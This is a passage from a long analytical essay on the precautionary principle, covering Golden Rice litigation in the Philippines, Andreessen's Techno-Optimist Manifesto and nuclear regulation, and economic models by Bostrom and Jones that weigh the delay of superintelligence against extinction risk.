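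Critics mostly accept the mathematics of ruin but deny that it applies to crops. Maize has depended on people for so long that it can hardly survive outside a field. Some modified plants do escape, and a herbicide-resistant lawn grass that spread from trial plots in Oregon in 2003 was still growing wild there more than a decade later. It was a nuisance for farmers and irrigation districts but did not threaten the biosphere. The line between genetic engineering and breeding is also less sharp than Taleb and colleagues make it. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to change many genes in seeds at random, and they have released thousands of the resulting varieties. If speed and novelty make GM crops dangerous, these varieties should be suspect too.

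Taleb and colleagues reply that biologists are the wrong experts to ask, just as a carpenter is the wrong expert on the odds at roulette, because the danger of a long series of bets is a matter of probability. But a probabilist can calculate those odds only by knowing how many pockets the wheel has. Similarly, judging whether a gene for insect resistance could spread far enough to destroy an ecosystem requires knowledge of plants and insects, which the formula for repeated exposure does not provide.

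Their position on vaccines is also hard to reconcile with their position on food. They say that vaccination carries no systemic risk and so falls outside the precautionary principle. Yet they apply the principle to GM corn partly because so many people eat it, and most of the world's children receive vaccines. They could reply that a vaccine does not usually reproduce and spread by itself, but that would leave only the ecological half of their case against GM crops.

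The evidence on ordinary harms is fairly reassuring. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed GM crops in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were less safe than other foods. Its committee compared health trends in North America with those in western Europe, where people eat much less GM food, and found no differences it could attribute to the crops. But it also reported that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used with some GM crops, which is a serious problem for farmers.

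The measured effect of GM crops on yields varies by place. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and reduced the quantity of pesticide by 37 percent, with larger yield gains in developing countries. The National Academies found little evidence that national yields in the United States had grown faster than before. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that, in surveys from four Philippine provinces, insect-resistant corn raised farm productivity by an average of 30 percent, although the seed cost about twice as much. These figures deserve some caution because ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology and presented them at an event for judges that it organized with an industry association.

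These findings do not refute Taleb and colleagues, who say that one should expect an absence of evidence before a rare disaster. But a ban can then be justified only by the conjecture of ruin, since the case for ordinary harm to health is weak. A ban also forgoes gains in yield and reductions in pesticide use.

### Golden Rice

A ban on Golden Rice harms people more directly. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, but not in the grain that people eat. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists in Switzerland and Germany, led the work to produce it there. The current strain uses genes from corn and a soil bacterium. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023), a pro-biotechnology account, the co-inventors donated the technology for humanitarian use. Up to 500,000 children go blind every year from lack of vitamin A, and half of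 them die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

The Philippines approved Golden Rice for food in 2019 and for planting in 2021, becoming the first country to allow its commercial cultivation. In late 2022, farmers at 17 sites harvested their first crop, more than 100 tons. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, a government body, planned for Golden Rice to make up a tenth of national rice production by 2027.

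Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and other opponents had meanwhile petitioned the courts for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Under the country's rules for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle when science has not fully established a causal link. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. The judges said conflicting scientific views and uncertainties gave rise to potentially severe threats, and they prohibited commercial growing until the government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". They modified the ruling that August but kept the ban, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty", as the Inquirer reported.

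The Philippine Rice Research Institute appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Even government projects meant to support the crop had stopped.

In some respects the order is a targeted restriction. It covers commercial growing of the two crops in the case, Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, and a national court can enforce it. Other GM crops have continued to spread in the Philippines. Farmers grew GM corn on 741,000 hectares in early 2025, and regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc in April 2026. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too. According to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, the network blames malnutrition on poverty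 and falling real wages, and would treat it with social and economic measures.

The condition for ending the ban cannot be met, because no test can give full scientific certainty about any crop, new or old. Philippine courts have also blocked some of the tests that could reduce the uncertainty. In 2013 the Court of Appeals permanently prohibited field trials of the genetically modified eggplant, as Justice Villarama recounts in *University of the Philippines vs. Greenpeace Southeast Asia (Philippines)*. The Supreme Court upheld the prohibition in December 2015 but reversed itself the following July because there was no longer a live dispute, according to Torres and Domingo (2016), in *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*.

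The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because Golden Rice was not available. This is the most quoted estimate of the harm done by delay, but it depends on the rice having been ready by 2002. The first strain, from 2000, contained very little beta-carotene. A much better one followed in 2005, and breeders then spent years putting the trait into varieties that farmers would want to grow. In trials that the International Rice Research Institute reported in 2014, the average yield was still lower than that of comparable local varieties. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that such problems, and not environmental activists, had held the crop back. Their explanation fits the early years quite well, but it does not cover the period since April 2024, when a court stopped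 cultivation after farmers had already harvested the rice.

The loss also depends on whether the children get vitamin A from other sources. Taleb and colleagues prefer traditional vitamin fortification, and they compare citing hunger to argue for GM crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. The comparison is unfair because no one has described how beta-carotene in rice could ruin the world. Fortification and vitamin capsules help but miss many children, so Golden Rice could be useful even where both exist.

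### Conditions for a workable principle

Limiting the principle to risks of ruin removes most of Sunstein's objection, because in most disputes no option threatens ruin, so the principle does not apply. But this limit also makes it very important to decide which conjectures of ruin count. Taleb and colleagues say that an analyst can tell whether a harm could spread globally without knowing exactly what the harm would be. This test is useful for pathogens, which are known to spread, but it is too broad for general use, because almost any successful product now reaches most of the world and an imaginative opponent can suppose that it has an unknown flaw.

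The philosopher Daniel Steel offered a more demanding framework in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Anyone who uses the principle must specify how bad the harm is, how well supported the claim of harm has to be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel involves consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

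The precautionary case for banning Golden Rice is hard to make consistently. Suppose a court bans the crop on weak evidence that it might seriously harm health. The ban might also seriously harm health, by prolonging vitamin A deficiency, and the evidence for this harm is much stronger, so the version of the principle that justified the ban also rules it out. The court could raise the threshold from serious harm to global ruin, so that deficiency no longer counted against the ban. But it would then need a credible account of how the rice could cause global ruin, which Taleb and colleagues do not provide. The case is different for a pathogen engineered to spread easily between people, because the way it could kill millions is well understood and stopping one experiment rarely threatens a disaster of the same size.

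Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite harm because it is permanent, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. Pascal's wager uses the same reasoning about an infinite reward. On this reasoning, someone could stop any project by inventing a story in which it destroys the Earth. Taleb and colleagues partly block this by appealing to nature's record. They say scratching one's nose is safe because the planet has survived trillions of small disturbances. Physicists used a similar argument for the Large Hadron Collider, since cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. The argument can't show that an activity with no natural counterpart is safe, because there is no such record to appeal to.

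A regulator could decide to ignore any risk of ruin below one in a million. But a thousand separate projects, each with a risk of one in a million, would together carry a risk of about one in a thousand, and if a thousand more followed every year, the result would be the risk in the first row of the table. A limit on the combined risk would avoid this, much as Ord's risk budget does, but someone would have to estimate each project's share. Dropping the claim that ruin is infinitely bad would also help, because a regulator could then treat the loss of humanity's future as enormous and still dismiss the most far-fetched scenarios.

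The restricted principle is weakest when both options could lead to ruin. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* notes that always eliminating the worst case may, among other problems, forfeit very large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Taleb and colleagues advise removing the source of a threat instead of adding a new intervention. This makes sense for pollution, but nobody can remove the source of asteroids or natural pandemics, and a technology that protected people from them might be dangerous in other ways. If such a threat carries a 0.3 percent risk of ruin over a century, and a protective technology would cut this to 0.1 percent while adding 0.1 percent of its own, building it would lower the total risk to about 0.2 percent. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would hide this difference, and Steel's consistency condition would rule out both building the technology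 and banning it if each threat passed his test for evidence. The regulator has to compare the two probabilities, even if the estimates are rough, but the principle was meant for cases in which nobody knows them.

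## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the case of nuclear power

Regulators can compare the risks of a technology with the risks of doing without it and still get the answer badly wrong. The American investor Marc Andreessen thinks rich countries have made this mistake for decades, above all with nuclear power. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) includes this complaint in his general case against slowing any technology, including AI. Andreessen helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, and his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI.

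### From growth to "a form of murder"

Andreessen's manifesto is about 5,000 words long and consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". He argues that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and the use of resources has physical and political limits, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. Whatever slows technology, on this view, makes people poorer and eventually kills some of them.

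He makes this argument most strongly about AI. He writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

The early steps have good support. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949. The link from growth to longer lives is weaker. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. These are technologies, but governments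 often supplied them.

Andreessen's best economic point comes from William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create. Andreessen takes this to show that innovation is philanthropic. It also means a rule that costs a company a little profit may deprive the public of fifty times as much value. But companies may also bear little of the harm their innovations do to others, and an average across the economy does not show which technologies are harmful.

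The last step of the argument is weak because technology as a whole can save lives even if slowing a particular technology also saves lives. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, nearly all of them in other countries. Someone can accept everything Andreessen writes about growth and still be glad that Kelsey delayed its approval.

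The charge of murder has a similar gap. If an official who delays a life-saving system is a murderer, a company that rushes out a lethal one is at least as guilty, and nobody can tell which case they are in without estimating the risks of both delay and haste. Still, the rhetoric has a serious point behind it, because officials have a standing incentive to be too careful. The victims of a drug that regulators approved too early can be identified and have lawyers, while nobody can identify the people who died because a good drug came a year late.

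### The list of enemies and the replies to it

Near the end, Andreessen names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under twelve names, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth, and "trust and safety", the usual name for the departments that remove fraud and abuse from online platforms.

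Only two of the twelve, de-growth and "the limits of growth", are plainly opposed to growth. Existential risk fits the list especially badly, because for Bostrom it includes permanent stagnation, which is the first item in Andreessen's list of things to fight. Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, even one that technology created, but he does not discuss the possibility that a technology might end growth by killing everyone. In all his examples, such as pandemics, which led to vaccines, people lived with the problem until somebody solved it. The vaccines for COVID-19 came after the disease had already killed more than a million people. Andreessen names Postrel among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and he relies on the same kind of learning as she does, which is possible only if some people survive.

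Several early critics thought the list spoiled a good case. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, Andreessen would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list. His own firm has a written code of ethics, and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. Meyer (2023) objected in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* that Andreessen attacked everything between his own position and that of the most extreme opponents of technology. Meyer wanted the same abundance and saw risk management as a way to choose how to reach it.

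Meyer also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. This was a little unfair, because an open letter in March 2023 had asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Doctors and chemists use general models too, so a delay to frontier AI could postpone some cures, and people who propose a delay have to count that loss.

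The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, pointed out that Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical study. Marcus also listed things the manifesto leaves out, including thalidomide, Chernobyl and the rules that have made flying extremely safe. Defenders answered that a manifesto is meant to declare beliefs and rally supporters. That excuses the tone, but Andreessen also makes factual claims about what causes deaths, which can be true or false even in a manifesto.

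404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* drew attention to Andreessen's financial interest. He wants markets alone to decide how society uses technology, which would benefit venture capitalists like him. This is a reason to check his evidence, but it does not make him wrong.

In reply, the economist John Quiggin argues that the precautionary principle, which he reads as placing the burden of proof on innovators, suits some fields and not others. Most people want a company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but nobody asks this of a new restaurant menu. In finance, the burden falls on those who object to an innovation, and Quiggin thinks the 2008 crisis showed how badly that can go. Apocalyptic AI scenarios do not convince him, but he has not seen a convincing argument that they cannot happen either, so he would rather slow AI development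 until people understand the consequences.

### Andreessen's case since 2023

Andreessen has moved towards ordinary politics without withdrawing the manifesto. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the chief threat to technology startups and linked their survival to American technological supremacy. On this account, regulation mainly harms small companies and the national interest. That claim is easier to check than an estimate of how many people an unbuilt technology would have saved.

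Andreessen still describes AI much as he did in 2023, when he called it a philosopher's stone that makes sand think. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him in May 2026 to sell AI to the public, he compared it to alchemy that turns sand into thought. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen, complains that he gave no example of anything AI would do better for anyone. He has been more definite about work. A month before the interview, he dismissed stories of job losses from AI as "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*.

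He now has far more influence over policy. Spider's Web reports that he sits on the president's council on science and technology and on a Pentagon advisory body, and that his firm and its founders are together the largest disclosed donor of the current American election cycle. It also cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that White House officials call the firm before doing anything about AI, which the White House denies.

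Nuclear power remains a favourite example on his side of the debate. In October 2026 the American radio host Erick Erickson argued against AI safety regulation in *The Resurgent Doomers* by citing the hundred reactors that the United States never built.

### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", but German officials developed the principle, which they called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, mainly for air pollution. Germany's clean air law of 1974 required precaution against harmful emissions. In the 1980s the government relied on the principle to cut sulphur from coal-fired power stations, which Germans blamed for dying forests.

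The word *Vorsorge* appears earlier in nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required licence applicants to take whatever precautions against damage were necessary given the current state of science and technology, but its first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that citizens must accept a small residual risk, because demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any technology that needs a licence. West Germany went on building reactors under these rules, and by the late 1980s they produced about a third of its electricity.

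American nuclear regulation also developed without the German principle. Its legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the precautionary principle did not become prominent in American debates until the 1990s. Andreessen has a better case if he means a precautionary attitude rather than the doctrine. American regulators assume that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, although studies can hardly detect an effect at very low levels. They also require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the legal limit. Together these rules put the burden of proof on the operator, much as the Wingspread participants later recommended.

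Andreessen also says that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. In a speech that November, Nixon set a goal of energy self-sufficiency by 1980 and asked for faster licensing. The figure of 1,000 came from a forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission, which assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing as fast as it had in the 1960s. But growth slowed after the oil crisis, interest rates rose, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

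### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Reactors also became much more expensive to build. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the cost of American plants into components and modelled why each had changed. They found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering services and worker supervision, rather than from the reactor and its equipment.

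They then examined the containment building, the concrete and steel shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety requirements explained roughly a third of the increase, and falling productivity explained much of the rest. On recent projects, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

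The true share of regulation is probably higher than a third. If a rule changes while a plant is half built, workers may have to remove finished pipes and wait for new drawings, and the accounts will record some of this as supervision or poor productivity. Even so, regulation cannot be the whole story. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. The builders had begun with an unfinished design and suppliers who were out of practice, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. South Korea regulates its reactors too, yet Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs there had fallen as the country built similar designs again and again. (Critics objected that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures.)

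Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, estimated in 2017 that if reactors had continued to get cheaper and spread as they did in the 1960s, they would have replaced enough coal and gas to avoid up to 9.5 million deaths. Such a figure would support Andreessen's argument, but Lang obtained it by extending a short early trend for decades. It is safer to rely on estimates for the reactors that utilities actually built. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then both at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

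### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

Evidence on closing existing reactors is stronger, because researchers can observe what replaced them. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped, and utilities were burning imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, and by much less in those that had depended less on nuclear power.

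The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate the effect on health. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more of them died in very cold weather. In the 21 cities they studied, which have 28 percent of Japan's population, higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. If the rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,500. These figures exclude deaths from the smoke of the additional fossil fuel. By comparison, the evacuation around the plant killed roughly 1,200 people, many of them old or ill, and one projection put the eventual deaths from radiation at about 130.

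These figures count heavily against a shutdown that lasted for years, though they do not show that Japan should have kept every reactor running in the weeks after the accident, when nobody knew which other plants were vulnerable. More caution beforehand could have prevented both the accident and the shutdown. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea. Fukushima's operator, Tepco, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible there, but put off building defences.

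Germany closed reactors that had not had an accident. It shut eight soon after Fukushima and had closed ten of its 17 by the end of 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to estimate how each would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to the resulting air pollution and put the total cost to society at $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with pollution deaths still the largest part.

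Their calculation takes the growth of wind and solar power as given. If the phase-out made Germany build them faster, it did less harm than they estimated. Even after a large correction for this, the harm would outweigh the avoided risk of accidents, because Jarvis and colleagues found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk for closure to look worthwhile. The World Health Organization projected in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. At 1,100 deaths a year, the German closures would have caused more deaths than that in under four years.

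So Andreessen is right that precaution about nuclear power has killed people, at least in these two countries. His remedy is less convincing today. Quiggin points out that by 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity. This comparison overstates solar power's contribution, since panels produce nothing at night and reactors run nearly all the time. A year's new panels would generate roughly as much electricity as 70 gigawatts of reactors. That is still a lot, and it means a country that refuses to build a *new* reactor no longer has to burn coal instead.

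### Loosening the American rules, 2024 to 2026

American politicians of both parties now accept part of the complaint. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. It also cut fees for advanced reactor applicants. In May 2025 President Trump, who wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it that every dose of radiation is harmful, and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. In March 2026 the commission approved construction of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming for TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, about two years after the company applied.

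The new mission statement corrects a fault by making the regulator consider what people lose when a plant is not built. A fixed deadline is cruder, since some designs are harder to evaluate than others. Neither change will do much about unfinished designs or low productivity on building sites, so if Eash-Gates and colleagues are right, faster licensing alone will not make reactors cheap.

A serious accident could also undo the reform. Germany closed its reactors because of a failure in Japan, and an industry that wants to grow quickly has good reason to avoid causing the next panic. Some accelerationists now make this argument about AI. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the consultant and writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) sums up his case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

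### Reactor accidents and unbounded losses

Reactors can be compared with coal because the damage from even the worst reactor accidents is limited. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, in which the core burned without a proper containment building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people. Yet the other three reactors on the site went back to making electricity, and the last ran until December 2000. Engineers changed the design of similar reactors elsewhere. Regulators can estimate how often such accidents happen and how many people they kill, then compare the result with the deaths from coal smoke.

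Limited losses can still be too large for a company to pay. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion, and Tepco survived only with public money. The United States has capped the liability of reactor owners since 1957, because private insurers would not cover a major accident. Andreessen attacks experts who enjoy "total insulation from the consequences", but for almost 70 years the law has partly insulated the industry he wants to expand, and safety rules are part of what the public gets in return.

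No such calculation is possible for a technology that might kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability and the loss has no comparable limit. The deaths that delay would cause still matter, and economists have tried to weigh them against the chance of extinction. The nuclear figures don't resolve that question, since they come from accidents that left nearly everyone alive. They are a better guide to AI whose failures stay limited. If software that reads X-rays misses some tumours, hospitals can count its errors, compare them with those of radiologists, and find that keeping it out of use would kill more patients.

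Nuclear weapons are a far greater danger than a reactor meltdown. Andreessen quotes with approval an American official who in 1953 called atomic bombs a "shield against the barbarians", but, as Marcus observes, Andreessen never mentions nuclear war. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and in 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries accept international inspections of their nuclear material but remain free to build power stations. These inspections are a targeted measure against weapons, and a government could keep them in full while repealing every excessive rule about reactor construction.

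## Economic models of growth, delay and extinction

Andreessen argues that slowing AI is a form of murder because people die waiting for the technology, but he leaves out the chance that it kills everyone. Bostrom and several economists have modeled both effects together. In their models, the largest acceptable risk of extinction ranges from almost zero to just short of certainty, depending mainly on whose lives count and how much extra income is worth.

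### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for developing technology faster. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and Bostrom supposes that each could support 10 billion people. On that assumption, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Anyone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

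Bostrom concludes the opposite, that utilitarians of this kind should maximize safety rather than speed, because a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future. Ord later argued this too. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, about the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

The result depends on giving future people nearly full weight. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, which means counting later benefits for less, but it would fail at a constant rate of even 1 percent a year. Delaying the whole future by a year would then reduce its value by 1 percent, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year's delay.

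The delay must also be safe. If the background risk of extinction were only 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10 million years. The 10-million-year figure is useful for comparing small delays with small reductions in risk, but it isn't a recommendation to wait that long.

Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which people matter only if they exist now or will exist whatever anyone does. On this view extinction is bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, a harm comparable in scale to poverty and disease. Speed matters too, because living people can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe.

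### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares launching one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

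The 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing. If a successful superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left their lifespans unchanged, the acceptable risk would fall to 77 percent. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would fall to 25 percent. Doubts about medicine alone therefore do not reduce the acceptable risk to a level that ordinary caution would allow.

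Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let the risk start at p and fall at a continuous rate r, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best length of time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 19 percent. Another year would cut it by a little under two percentage points, but about 2.5 percent of the population would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

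Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against the background risk of other existential catastrophes. As an illustration, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk again falls by a tenth each year from 50 percent, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of about 38 years, when the risk at launch is about 1 percent. Safety research goes equally fast in both calculations, but a year's delay means losing 2.5 percent of the people now alive in the earlier calculation and a 0.1 percent chance of losing the whole future in this one.

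However, a high risk does not always justify waiting. In Bostrom's simplest model, if safety improves by only 1 percent a year, an immediate launch is best at a risk of 50 percent, because people die faster than the technology becomes safer. With future life discounted at 3 percent a year, the best wait in the same case is 29 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again.

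A more realistic version separates building the system from deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the real thing, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, where the capability is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If people could also choose how soon to reach the capability, they would do best to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When tests can show how dangerous a system is, he would launch if the results are good and wait if they are not, instead of fixing a date in advance.

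The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice about reaching the capability better than his advice about deploying it. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire. Work might move into secret or military programmes, or chips might keep improving, making progress more abrupt afterwards. Enforcement could become oppressive, and a temporary halt could become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its head start to work on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

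*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of future generations. Bostrom says in a note opening the online version that an overall judgment would need to include other important factors. A reply in the paper's online discussion, apparently by him, adds that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". The 2026 paper therefore does not withdraw his 2003 argument. Bostrom also concedes that effective anti-ageing medicine could justify waiting decades if it arrived without superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

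### Income, lifespan and the curvature of utility

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) includes future generations but gives them less weight than people alive today. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long a society should run the AI under those conditions.

Jones's answer starts with the value of a year of life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. For Americans it is about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. This ratio of the value of a year of life to consumption rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and additional income benefits them less. Jones shows that a society should keep running the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk.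 With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, it should stop when the ratio has risen from 6 to 10.

How soon that happens depends on gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, or well-being, and utility has no upper limit. The society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the society should not run the AI at all for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

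The effect of γ is easier to see in a simplified illustration. Suppose that AI will either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply consumption by ten. Death has a utility of zero, and present consumption, c₀ = 1, has a utility of 6. For other levels of consumption,

u(c) = 6 + ln c if γ = 1, and u(c) = 6 + (1 − c^(1−γ))/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

The gamble is worth taking if the extinction risk is below

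δ* = 1 − u(c₀)/u(10c₀).

When γ is 1, the tenfold increase raises utility from 6 to 8.3, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. When γ is 2, utility rises only to 6.9, and the limit is 13 percent. The table compares these results with the limits Jones calculated for a one-off risk in a fuller model, where consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

| γ | Illustration: consumption rises tenfold | Fuller model: 10 percent growth | Fuller model: infinite consumption | Fuller model: 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
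|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the fuller model) | 28% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 8% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1. At those values, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because utility is already fairly close to its upper limit.

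Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of thing that extinction takes away. Andreessen's argument is therefore stronger when he appeals to medicine than when he appeals to growth in general.

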